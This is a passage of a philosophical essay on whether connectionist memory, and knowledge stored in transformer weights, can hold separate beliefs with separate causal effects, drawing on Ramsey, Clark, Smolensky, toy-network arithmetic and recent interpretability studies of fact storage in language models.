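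The boundary also depends on the input code. If another unit encodes *p* as (1, −1), its weights must satisfy a different condition. Networks A and B have the same input codes, so this does not affect the comparison between them. But there is no reason to expect two people's brains to encode "dogs have fur" in the same way, or to have the same number of connections. If the number of connections differs, the brains don't have the same weight space. We could say that believers have weights that give a high total to whatever pattern encodes *p* in their own case. We would then need an independent account of what makes a pattern encode *p*, whereas the experimenters simply chose the patterns for Networks A and B.

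Hidden units make it harder to describe what networks with the same belief have in common. Network A needs them for its task, and its weights and biases define a 73-dimensional space. The settings that produce an output above 0.9 for "Dogs have fur" still form a region of that space, but the region may not have a simple shape or obey simple laws.

The two-unit solution to Network A's task illustrates this. Its hidden units have thresholds of 3.5 and 7.5, and its output unit has weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of ½. Swapping the hidden units produces a second network that gives the same, correct output for every sentence, including "true" for "Dogs have fur". If we average the two networks, both hidden units have a threshold of 5.5 and both output weights are 0. The output unit's total is then always 0, which is below its threshold, so the averaged network classifies every sentence as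 false.

Matching up the hidden units before averaging would remove this problem, but two networks that had solved the task in different ways might have no corresponding units to match. Looking only at the output unit would not help much either. The output unit still divides its own weight space in two, but the position of the boundary depends on the hidden pattern that the sentence produces, and that pattern differs from one network to the next. We could say only that each network's output weights produce "true" from whatever hidden pattern "Dogs have fur" creates in that network, which adds very little to the observation that they all output "true". Smolensky's strategy therefore needs a richer description of networks with hidden units than the half-space provides, and clusters of hidden-unit activity are one place to look for it.

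### Stich and Warfield's reply

Stich and Ted Warfield replied to Clark and Smolensky in the same volume as Smolensky's 1995 chapter. Stich cites their reply in his review of Clark's book, where he says he is "not at all convinced" that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them. He adds that if it does, philosophers should stop making pronouncements about what people think and do serious empirical work, since the details of folk psychology are no more open to armchair analysis than those of folk physics.

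This doubt makes the dispute over projectable predicates less important for both sides. Ramsey and colleagues had argued that common sense takes believers in *p* to be a real kind, and that connectionism shows they are not. Suppose both claims are true. People used to think that jade was a single mineral, until chemists found that it was two. "Jade" turned out to be a poor term for mineralogists, but nobody concluded that there was no jade. If belief is like jade, the people who believe *p* could be a chaotic set and still believe it. By the same reasoning, Smolensky would not have established that beliefs exist merely by finding a kind that fits what common sense says about them.

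The comparison is not perfect, because jade has only two varieties, while any number of networks can store "dogs have fur". Still, the doubt is a considerable concession from someone who co-wrote the 1990 paper, since that paper's argument starts from the claims of commonsense psychology.

### Something in common, but nothing separate

Even if we knew everything that believers have in common, we would not know which belief Clouseau used. Let *p* be the proposition that the hotel is closed and *q* the proposition that the train is not running. A unit with weights (1, 0) classifies both as true, and changing the weights to (½, ½) would remove only its belief in *q*.

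But as long as the unit has both beliefs, the same two weights satisfy the condition for *p* and the condition for *q*, whatever the unit is doing. If Clouseau reaches his conclusion because of the hotel on one evening and because of the train on another, his weights may be exactly the same both times.

In a semantic network these issues go together, because the node that two believers share is also what can be active in one search and idle in another. If people's beliefs are stored in a distributed network, those who believe *p* could have something important in common even if none of them had a separate state for that belief. So connectionists who want to save everyday explanations of why Clouseau reached his conclusion have to find some other difference between the two evenings.

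## How one stored belief rather than another could cause an inference

Andy Clark denied that this difference has to be a separate state inside Clouseau. In *Radical Ascent* (1991), a symposium with Stich, he proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that belief. Philosophers call this kind of condition a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise.

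Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She believes that there has been a crash and also that cats have fur. She would not have dialled if she had not seen the crash, but she would have dialled even if she had never believed that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash caused the call and her belief about cats did not, which agrees with common sense. This reasoning does not depend on where her brain stores the two beliefs. Both counterfactuals could be true even if the same connections held both beliefs, in storage that Clark was happy to call "inextricably mushy".

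The proposal fits Clark's general view of everyday explanation. A good high-level description may group together physically quite different mechanisms. Clark argued in *Beyond Eliminativism* that talk of beliefs may do this even if it doesn't pick out discrete states of individual processing.

### Conditions on the whole believer

Counterfactuals of this kind are easy to satisfy. A thermostat would not have turned on the heating if it had not registered the cold, yet few of us think it believed the room was cold. Clark's two conditions on believers rule out the thermostat, because they require a grasp of the relevant concepts and a conscious mental life.

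Both conditions apply to the whole creature. Once it meets them, we use counterfactuals to decide which of its beliefs caused what. Clark called this two-stage procedure "dog-legged", after a path with a sharp bend. We don't look for a separate state for each belief at either stage.

To use the test, we need some idea of what the agent would have been like without the belief. That is easy for the woman who saw the crash, because she could have been looking the other way, but harder for a belief that someone has had for years. Network A gave the right answer to "Cats have legs" although its makers had left that sentence out of its training, so we can't assume that a network would lack a belief if nobody had trained the network on it.

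### The belief waiting in reserve

Stich objected to the proposal on different grounds. Suppose that Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying because he thinks of the train. He has also long believed that the hotel is closed, but that belief plays no part in this inference. Without his belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. If so, the counterfactual is false, even though the belief about the train caused the inference.

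Stich adds that this is not unusual, and Alice's two reasons for going to the office raised the same problem for Ryle's followers.

The objection seems right, but it applies to simple counterfactual accounts of any sort of cause. If Ann burns down a barn while Bill waits with matches in case she fails, the barn would have burned without her. We can still tell that Ann burned it down, because we could follow the fire from her match to the hay. So the failure of Clark's test doesn't show that there is no fact about which belief Clouseau used. It does remove Clark's reason for thinking that there could be such a fact in a memory where we have no separate processes to follow.

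A finer test might do better. Suppose Clouseau thinks of the train if he has the belief about it, thinks of the hotel only if he doesn't think of the train, and reaches his conclusion if he thinks of either. The table shows what would happen if we changed him in various ways.

| Change to Clouseau | Train comes to mind | Hotel comes to mind | Concludes that the butler is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
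| None | yes | no | yes |
| Remove the train belief | no | yes | yes |
| Remove the hotel belief | yes | no | yes |
| Remove both beliefs | no | no | no |
| Remove the train belief and keep the hotel out of his mind | no | no | no |

We could remove the reserve belief before running Clark's test. With the hotel belief gone, Clouseau's conclusion depends on the train belief, as we wanted. But if we remove the train belief instead, his conclusion depends on the hotel belief in the same way, so this test doesn't show which belief he used.

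It works better to leave the hotel belief in place and hold it as inactive as it actually was. Removing the train belief then prevents the conclusion, as the last row of the table shows. If we instead remove the hotel belief and keep the train belief active, Clouseau still reaches his conclusion. The test therefore correctly counts the train belief, and not the hotel belief, as a cause of the inference.

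However, this test assumes that the hotel's coming to mind is a separate event from the train's coming to mind, and that it could have happened but did not. A network that passes through different activation patterns for the two thoughts would have such events, as Egan's account of occurrent belief requires. They would be missing from a network that goes from question to answer in one step, and Ramsey and colleagues found no sense in asking which belief caused the inference in networks of this second kind.

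### Whether every belief is always at work

We could instead give up the idea that only some of a person's beliefs cause a given inference. Gerard O'Brien asked in a 1991 paper whether connectionism might be common sense, and Stich answered in a short reply about causal holism, the view that everything in a memory contributes to whatever the memory causes. If common sense were already holist, a network that used all its stored information for every answer would not threaten the claim that beliefs exist.

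Common sense is holist up to a point. Clouseau's inference depends on many beliefs besides the ones about the hotel and the train, such as the belief that nobody can arrive on a train that isn't running. By Clark's test, these background beliefs also cause his conclusion, and we would hardly object to that. Corbi also answers the 1990 argument by rejecting its claim that everyday attitudes are discrete.

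But a holism strong enough to cover the networks would imply that the caller's belief about cats helped cause her to dial 999. It would also imply that whenever Alice went to the office wanting to send an e-mail, that wish helped cause her to go, and people plainly allow that it may not have. They accept that many beliefs work together in an inference, but still expect most of a person's beliefs to be inactive at any given time. A defender of distributed memory therefore has to show how part of what it stores could be inactive.

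### Distribution and superposition

Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that distributed storage alone does not make it harder to explain how one stored belief rather than another could cause an inference. He thought that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by some of the information in it comes from superposition. He then built on an account of Clark's to argue that even superposition does not undermine such explanations, and that they are informative.

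Even if each belief were spread across many weights, we could erase or trace either one separately as long as each had its own group of weights. The difficulty begins when the two beliefs share the same weights.

Suppose a single unit has four inputs and outputs their weighted sum. The code for a question about the hotel is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the code for a question about the train is (1, −1, 1, −1). To store the answer "yes" to a question, we divide its code by four and add the result to the weights. We call what we add the *trace* of that belief.

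| | Weights |
|---|---|
| Hotel trace | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Train trace | (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) |
| *Sum:* the unit's weights | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) |

The unit outputs 1 for each question. If we subtract the hotel trace, the weights become (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25), and the output falls to 0 for the hotel but remains 1 for the train. The two-weight network described earlier also let us change one answer without affecting the other.

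We can also work out how much each trace contributes to an output, by multiplying the input by that trace alone.

| Input | From the hotel trace | From the train trace | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0.8, 1, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The weights and the output are the same in every row, but the answer draws on different traces. The input (1, 1, 1, −1) resembles both codes equally, so the answer draws equally on both traces. The last input mostly resembles the question about the hotel, and might represent the butler's story on an evening when the hotel stands out more to Clouseau. For this unit, we can make sense of the idea that one stored proposition is active on one occasion and another on the next, though Ramsey and colleagues could not. The difference between the two evenings is in the input.

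The contributions also explain why Clark's test has trouble with reserve beliefs. Suppose Clouseau hears the version of the story coded (1, 1, 1, −1) and concludes that the butler is lying if the output is above some threshold. Removing either belief's trace would leave an output of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.75, the conclusion depends on both beliefs, so both pass Clark's test. If the threshold is 0.4, either belief is enough by itself, so both fail, even though each supplied half of the output.

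A serious objection to all this is that exactly the same thing happens in the unit for both questions. The codes for the hotel and the train differ only in their second and fourth numbers, and the unit's second and fourth weights are zero. For either question, the first and third inputs add 0.5 each and the others add nothing. If we watched the unit at work, we would see no difference between an answer that draws on the hotel trace and one that draws on the train trace. They differ only in what would have happened if we had changed the weights.

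Storing a third item would usually remove the zeros, but each weight would still act as one number and not as a bundle of traces. Whether the example is enough for belief therefore depends on the distinction Curry uses between dependence and production. The answer about the hotel depends on the hotel trace, in that the answer would have been different without the trace. It is much less clear that the trace *produced* the answer. If everyday talk about reasons is about production, as the case of Alice suggests, Clark and Haybron have defended a weaker kind of explanation than people usually intend.

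### When stored items overlap

The traces in this example come apart cleanly because the codes are at right angles. In general, if a unit with *n* weights has stored the codes *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on in this way, its output for an input *x* is

*y* = (*p*₁ · *x*)/*n* + (*p*₂ · *x*)/*n* + …

Each term is the overlap between the input and one stored code. For codes made of 1s and −1s, a code's overlap with itself is 1, and the overlap between two codes at right angles is 0. The response to a question depends only on that question's trace if its code has no overlap with any other code the unit has stored.

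If the train instead has the code (1, 1, 1, −1), its overlap with the hotel's code is 0.5. The weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output for either question is 1.5, with 1 coming from the trace of the belief in question and 0.5 from the trace of the other. If the unit answers "yes" when the output is above 1.25, did its belief about the hotel help to cause its "yes" about the train?

Clark's test requires removing the hotel belief, and there is now more than one way to do that. One way is to undo the lesson by subtracting the hotel trace. The output for the hotel then falls to 0.5 and the output for the train falls to 1, so the unit no longer answers "yes" to either question. If we remove the belief this way, it was a cause of the answer about the train.

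We could instead make the smallest change to the weights that lowers the output for the hotel by the same amount and leaves the output for the train alone, which is to subtract (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2). The output for the hotel again falls to 0.5, but the output for the train stays at 1.5. The unit still answers "yes" about the train when the hotel belief is removed this way, so by this test the hotel belief played no part in that answer.

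Clark's counterfactual doesn't specify which of these units lacks the belief. When the codes are at right angles, the two methods make exactly the same change, so there is no need to choose between them. Separateness in such a memory is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how much the codes overlap, not on how many weights each item uses.

A memory with many weights can keep the overlap between stored items low. Two random codes of 1s and −1s typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of weights, so the overlap is about 0.01 with 10,000 weights. If the unit has stored a hundred such items, the other ninety-nine together will typically shift the answer to any one question by about 0.1 in either direction, which is small compared with the 1 from the item's own trace.

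But related beliefs are unlikely to have random codes. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have fleas" share most of their active input units in Network A, and similar codes are useful because they let a network extend what it has learned to new cases. Two facts about dogs may therefore be hard to separate in a memory, even if either is easy to separate from a fact about trains. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train may be somewhat easier to separate, since hotels and trains have little to do with each other, though both beliefs bear on the same butler.

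Like the two-weight network, the unit only adds, so its output is the exact sum of the traces' contributions. In a network with hidden units, the effect of removing one item can depend on what else is stored, and the output may not divide into separate contributions this way. We would then have to find out by experiment whether the stored items have separate effects.

### Intervening on states inside a network

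Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe what such an experiment would have to establish. Like Clark, they ask what would have happened if things had been different, but they ask this about states inside the system. Such experiments are seldom possible with a brain, but in an artificial network researchers can record every unit and set any of them to any value.

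A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. An *interchange intervention* sets a variable to the value it would have had if the system had received some other input. In Clouseau's case, we could find out what state his thoughts about the train would be in if the butler had said he came back by taxi, and put them in that state while Clouseau listens to the real story. If we also kept the hotel out of his mind, we would have the case in the last row of the earlier table.

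This assumes that the system has a variable for the train. Geiger and colleagues illustrate what having a variable means with a circuit that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One variable records whether the first two inputs match, another records whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if those two variables have the same value. They compare this circuit with a neural network of thirteen units. The network's first two hidden units have equal values exactly when the first two inputs match, though neither unit alone records whether they match. A second pair of hidden units does the same for the last two inputs.

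The network implements the circuit because interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. If *L* is the network, *H* the circuit and *i* an intervention on the network, the requirement is

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here Run gives the final values of all the variables, τ translates the network's values into the circuit's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the circuit. When each variable in the circuit has its own group of units in the network, and no unit is in more than one group, Geiger and colleagues call the circuit a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

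We can now ask whether some model with one variable for the hotel belief and another for the train belief is an abstraction of Clouseau's memory. This question is more precise than whether his beliefs are functionally discrete. It is also more demanding than Clark's test, because the model must correctly predict the effect of every permitted intervention, not just the removal of one belief.

The four-weight memory fails the requirement of separate groups because its weights are not divided into one group for the hotel and another for the train. But Geiger and colleagues also consider redescribing a system in new variables, provided that each old state corresponds to exactly one new state. We could describe the four weights by how much they contain of the hotel trace, the train trace and two further patterns at right angles to both. The hotel and the train would then each have their own variable,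 and we could change either variable without changing the other.

But if any redescription were acceptable, we could find separate states almost anywhere. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit that has a variable for whether the first two inputs match and a variable for the final answer, but none for whether the last two inputs match. We can still define such a variable, because the last two inputs match exactly when the circuit's two internal variables have the same value. This definition turns the second circuit into the original one.

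The two circuits differ in how we can intervene on them. In the original circuit, we can set the variable for the first pair of inputs by fixing one value. To do the equivalent in the second circuit without disturbing the newly defined variable, we have to fix one value and also rewrite the rule for another. The four-weight memory is a better case than the second circuit because we can remove a trace by subtracting fixed amounts from the weights, without changing the unit's rule.

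Geiger and colleagues warn that loose standards for matching a system to a model may allow too many claims about what the system represents, and they recommend judging such matches by how well they support generalisation and prediction. That standard suits beliefs, which are supposed to have effects in many different situations. Suppose we had identified a variable for the hotel belief by asking Clouseau about the butler. We could then change it and predict that he would try to book a room there for the weekend, expect lights in the windows, and still believe the train was out of service. If predictions like these kept coming true, it would be hard to argue that the variable was only our way of describing his memory.

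## Networks built to keep their beliefs causally separate

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, tried to show by example that beliefs stored in the same units can have separate effects. They took the argument of Ramsey and colleagues to rest on the premise that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then every other representation they encode is active too. On this premise, if Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are stored in the same connections, he can never use one without the other. A single network in which one such representation is active while another is idle would refute the premise, and Forster and Saidel said they had one. It is the very simple network that Egan cites, in which they could add or delete one representation at a time.

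The premise that all sixteen propositions played a causal role in Network A's answer is slightly stronger than anything in the 1990 paper. Ramsey and colleagues wrote that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition played a causal role in that answer. But a network with the same kind of storage, in which this question had a clear answer, would be a problem for both claims.

Forster and Saidel concluded that everyday psychology and connectionism are complementary: each has its own limitations, and the two will develop together where they overlap. A year earlier, Saidel's dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism* (1993), had argued for a closer connection. It held that beliefs and desires properly explain only the behavior of creatures that learn, and that connectionist models account for this learning better than symbolic ones do. If so, anyone who wants to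 keep beliefs has a reason to welcome connectionist models. But theories that develop together can still conflict, and the 1990 argument concerns networks that compete with other psychological models. So the two theories are complementary only if networks can have beliefs with separate effects, and the counterexample was supposed to show that they can.

Ramsey commented on a version of the paper at a conference in Montreal in 1992 and published a rejoinder in 1994. His main objection to the model, among several, was that none of its features is both truly distributed and causally discrete. He was inclined to agree with Forster and Saidel about projectability, however, and offered a revised account of what the 1990 paper should have said.

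### Spread out or shared

Whether Ramsey's main objection succeeds depends on what "distributed" means. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises Tim van Gelder's 1991 survey of the word's uses. In a common but weak sense, a representation is distributed if it is *extended*, meaning that many units represent each item, so losing one unit does little harm. But extended representations are not unique to connectionism. Psychologists who believe in mental images think that an image extends over a whole area of the cortex, and they usually count images as classical representations.

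Van Gelder preferred a stronger sense of "distributed", in which representations are superposed, so that the same resources represent different items. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), describes a single point in the space of possible representations that represents many contents at once. Network A fits this description, since one setting of its 73 weights and biases stores all sixteen propositions.

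Beliefs that are extended but not superposed (each spread over several units, but sharing none) can easily be active at different times. A network of such beliefs would not be a counterexample, because the premise is about representations that share units. If the discrete features in Forster and Saidel's model are extended but not superposed, Ramsey's objection is correct.

However, van Gelder also held that superposition comes in degrees, and that the degree depends on how we define and measure the resources. LibreTexts points out that even semantic networks have some superposition, because different concepts can share features. In the network Ramsey and colleagues used to model separate beliefs, "cats have paws" and "dogs have paws" would share the node for paws. So some sharing is compatible with separate beliefs, and Ramsey needs to say how much sharing makes a memory "truly" distributed.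 The word "distributed" has not become clearer since. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, finds two ideas in it, composition and superposition, and suggests a trade-off between them.

### Three beliefs in three weights

An invented network shows how much depends on the way we count. Suppose Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed, that the train is out of service, and that the local taxi firm has gone out of business. His memory has three hidden units, all connected to a single output unit. A claim to have stayed at the hotel activates units 1 and 2, a claim to have come by train activates units 2 and 3, and a claim to have come by taxi activates units 1 and 3. The output unit adds the weights from the active units and outputs "lying" if the total is above 1.75.

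| The butler's claim | Units on | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights ½, ½, 1½ | Total with weights ½, ½, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Train | 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 1½ |
| Taxi | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 1½ |

With all three weights at 1, the network rejects all three claims. If the butler mentions only the hotel, unit 3 stays off, so neither the train pair nor the taxi pair is complete. We can naturally say that the hotel belief is causally active and the other two are inactive, even though every unit serves two beliefs. We can also remove only the hotel belief by changing the weights to ½, ½ and 1½. The network then accepts the hotel claim but still rejects the other two.

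Whether this network is a counterexample to the premise depends on how we locate its beliefs. If we count the units that each claim activates, the hotel belief is in units 1 and 2 and the train belief is in units 2 and 3. Ramsey could then say that the beliefs are separate only because of the units they don't share. But we could also count the weights that must change to remove a belief while leaving the other totals exactly as they were. Removing any of the three beliefs this way changes all three weights, so on this count the beliefs are in exactly the same place, and the premise is false. The network works the same way whichever count we use, so to that extent the dispute is verbal.

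The dispute is partly about the meaning of "distributed". In the 1990 paper, Ramsey and colleagues call storage widely distributed when nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition. A network with separable beliefs isn't widely distributed by that definition, so it can't be a counterexample to the claim that widely distributed networks lack separate beliefs. This makes the claim close to a tautology, and the interesting questions are then about whether human memory is a network of that kind. If "distributed" means superposed, the claim could be false, and the three-weight network suggests that it is at least too general.

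But the dispute is partly substantive. When the butler mentions both the hotel and the train, as he does in the original story, all three units come on, including both taxi units, although nobody mentioned a taxi. The network is in the same state as if he had mentioned the hotel and the taxi, and we can't say that it used its belief about the hotel and not its belief about the train. If each belief had two units of its own, the taxi units would have stayed off. Because this network's beliefs share units, they have separate effects when the butler's claims come up one at a time, but not when he makes two of them together, which is the case that matters for Clouseau. A larger network might keep the two beliefs apart in time by taking up the hotel first and the train later, but we would still have to show that it does this.

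### Thousands of facts, one at a time

Dennett and other critics of the 1990 paper had also doubted that anyone could train networks like A and B on a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand. Some critics objected that such networks could not learn a fact from one telling, as people do. Ramsey and colleagues set these complaints aside because a false antecedent would make their conditional true. But a false antecedent would also make it true that if such networks are the right account of memory, everyone has twice as many beliefs as we thought.

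The worry that such networks can't store enough memories now looks weak. According to LibreTexts, a Hopfield network, whose interconnected units settle into stored patterns, can hold roughly 0.18*N* memories with *N* units. Other estimates are somewhat lower, and similar memories are harder to store than random ones. At 0.18*N*, 300,000 memories would need about 1.7 million units, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. Language models have also learned far more than a few hundred thousand facts, but whether they store them in the way the 1990 argument assumes is a separate question.

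Learning one fact at a time is a more interesting problem, because it has the same source as the supposed conflict with belief. Suppose we try to train the three-weight network out of its belief about the hotel by presenting only the hotel claim. Unit 3 is off, so training changes only the first two weights. If it lowers both to ½, all three totals fall below 1.75, as the last column of the table shows, and the network loses three beliefs instead of one. The hotel belief alone could be removed by a change that includes raising the third weight. Training on all three claims in turn could produce that change, but training on only the hotel claim could not.

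In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found this kind of interference in a network that they taught first to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network rapidly lost what it had learned about adding one. But being told where the keys are does not usually make Henry forget where he parked. If that is because his memory keeps new facts apart, then at least part of human memory differs from Network A in the respect the argument depends on. The critics' objection is therefore evidence about which beliefs, if any, the conditional threatens, and Ramsey and colleagues were too quick to set it aside.

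The small size of their network is also a problem for Forster and Saidel. In 1990, Ramsey and his co-authors asked critics to show that separate storage in such networks was likely and not merely possible, and a very simple network shows only that it is possible. In the three-weight network, I chose which units each claim would turn on and worked out the weights that would remove one belief. Ramsey's side can fairly ask whether a network that had learned thousands of facts from examples would be arranged so conveniently.

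But if beliefs can share weights and still have separate effects in even one possible network, Ramsey and colleagues can't infer that beliefs in human memory lack separate effects just because they share weights. They would need evidence about the kind of network that might really model human memory, which Networks A and B don't provide because they are toy networks too.

### A test that neither side could win by definition

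Evidence of that kind would have to come from a large network that had learned its facts through training. Many of those facts should be isolated, like the location of Henry's keys, so that the network could not answer by using a general rule. The test would also need a way to measure how much the facts share storage without assuming in advance whether they have separate effects.

A 2005 experiment by David Medler, Michael Dawson and Alan Kingstone, described in LibreTexts, shows how this might be done. Neuropsychologists often infer that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain when one patient has lost only the first and another has lost only the second. Martha Farah argued in 1994 that this inference is unsafe, because damage to distributed networks can produce equally selective losses. Medler and his colleagues replied that nobody had checked whether those networks were distributed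 throughout. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out how local each unit's function was, and then removed one unit at a time. The more local a unit's function, the more severe and specific the loss when they removed it.

This gives Ramsey some support, because the parts with separable effects were less distributed, and the experimenters could tell how distributed a part was independently of the effects of removing it. But they removed whole units, so they could not have found beliefs that were separable only as patterns across many weights, like those in the three-weight network. They also studied parts of a single skill, not thousands of independent facts.

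A better experiment would look for patterns as well as units, and it would need a stricter test than removal. If a unit only adds up its weighted inputs, and no question's code is a combination of the other codes, we can always change the unit's answer to one question without changing the others. Such a change might exist even if nothing in the network deserved to be called a belief. The test should therefore also require that removing the fact about the hotel changes conclusions that depend on it, including ones the researchers had not used to find the change. They would then have to give the network problems that it could solve using either of two facts, and check whether it sometimes uses only one of them.

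If facts that share nearly all their storage passed these tests, Forster and Saidel's conclusion would apply beyond their own model. If facts passed only when they shared little storage, Ramsey's objection would be a finding about networks and no longer just a consequence of what he means by "distributed".

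## Whether knowledge stored in transformer weights fits the argument's premises

Large language models are good candidates for such a test because they have learned many thousands of unrelated facts from text, and researchers can record and alter their internal activity. Nearly all are transformers, which store what they have learned in their weights, as Network A did, but use it in a more complicated way.

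### How a transformer answers a factual question

Suppose someone types "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the model continues with "German". The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector of several thousand numbers for each one. At this stage, the vector for "tongue" is the same as it would be in a sentence about the tongue of a shoe. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, of which Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28.

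Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. For each token, attention computes a weighted mixture of information from that token and the earlier ones, with the largest weights on the most relevant information. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model link "it" to the class. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Like Network A, it has hidden units between its input and output, but it has thousands of them and produces a vector instead of a single number.

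The layer adds both results to the vector it started with. If *x* is the vector at some position, *a* the contribution of attention and *m* the contribution of the feed-forward part, the next layer receives

*x* + *a* + *m*

Each position therefore has a running total that every layer adds to. After the last layer, the model uses the total at the final position, here the word "is", to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "German" should get the highest probability. As in Network A, only the weights carry over from one text to the next.

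*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of how a stored fact enters this process. Early attention layers gather the parts of the name "Angela Merkel" at its last token. Feed-forward layers then add information about her to the vector at that position. Finally, once the information that the question is about a mother tongue has reached the end of the sentence, attention there picks out the relevant attribute.

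A transformer passes through many activation patterns before it answers, and some of them concern things the text never mentions. Egan's account of how a standing belief has effects requires something like these patterns, and Network A had nothing comparable.

### Where a transformer keeps its facts

The 1990 argument applies only to networks in which nobody can isolate the part that represents a given proposition. In 2022, it looked as though transformers might not be such networks. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the vectors for the tower's name, so that the model no longer produced "Paris". They then put the original values back a few at a time and found that values from a certain middle layer did a lot to restore the answer. When they changed the weights in that layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome, it also began to generate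 advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower.

Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome looks very much like replacing one belief. But Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such changes seem to work in only one direction, since the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower.

Later tests cast doubt on the method. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is largely unrelated to the layer where editing works best. The traced layer also depends on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16 for one sentence, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. Tracing and editing do agree on the general area, which *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language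 Models* (2026) identifies as the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name. But those layers hold a great many facts, so finding the area does not isolate a particular belief.

Hochman and colleagues tested which layers a model needs for a given fact. They let the vector for "Angela Merkel" pass through only a few chosen layers, and in the layers between those they used vectors from a sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still produced "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. In two models of about eight billion weights each, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the network, was also enough to produce the answer. A fact therefore has no single place in these models, but it could still be separable from other facts, as a sentence stored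 in scattered parts of a computer's memory is separable from other sentences.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested separability directly. They searched for small sets of hidden units and attention components whose removal would impair only a model's answers about one fact in one kind of question, such as the capital of France in an open question. Other kinds included filling in a blank, choosing from a list and judging a statement true or false. For facts about countries' official languages in one model, removing such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, depending on the kind of question. Accuracy on the same fact in other kinds of question, and on other facts in the same kind of question, changed by at most 8%. These figures come from question wordings that the search had not used.

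Researchers can therefore isolate part of what a transformer has stored, which Ramsey and colleagues thought impossible in the networks they had in mind. But that part doesn't correspond to a belief as common sense understands it. If Henry believes that his keys are in the refrigerator, we expect him to say so when asked and to pick "refrigerator" from a list. Removing one of these sets would be like making him unable to say where his keys are but still able to pick "refrigerator" from the list.

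Models also seem to learn a fact separately for different kinds of question. Elhelo and colleagues followed another model through 105 saved stages of its training. They found 1,031 cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one kind of question and had become generally competent at a second kind. In 47.9% of these cases, it still failed to retrieve the fact in the second kind.

The 1990 paper compared a memory with one node for each proposition and a memory with no separable parts. The transformers in this study seem instead to store the same fact in many separate sets of parts, each used for a different kind of question. This finding calls for caution because the search was designed to find separate parts. The researchers even required the sets for different kinds of question not to overlap, but the sets were still almost entirely separate when they dropped that requirement.

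A network can be built with a single storage site for each fact. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a special memory in which one site carries between 93% and 98% of the weight when the model reads a given fact. The model uses the same site when that fact is one step in a longer inference, and interfering with other sites leaves the fact intact. This kind of memory comes close to propositional modularity, but ordinary transformers don't have it.

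### Neurons without meanings and features with them

Ramsey and colleagues also required that no single hidden unit, or small group of units, have a comfortable symbolic interpretation. Individual units in transformers mostly meet this requirement. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that a typical unit has many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers think this is partly because models represent more concepts than they have units.

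However, patterns across many units are often easier to interpret. To find them, researchers train a second network to reproduce a model's activity using far more units, only a few of which may be active at once. Chalmers describes how the AI company Anthropic did this in 2024 with its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The second network had 34 million units, with about a hundred active at any time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, although Claude did much of the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified the corresponding pattern in Claude, its replies kept returning to the bridge.

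Researchers call such patterns *features*. They are the general kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted they could not rule out. They came from training, whereas Smolensky's vectors came from the network's builder. A defender of the 1990 argument can reply that most features represent concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers notes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* might be active whether a model is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Features are also activation patterns, so finding one for the Golden Gate Bridge shows little about how the weights store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco.

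### A theory of the model instead of a theory of people

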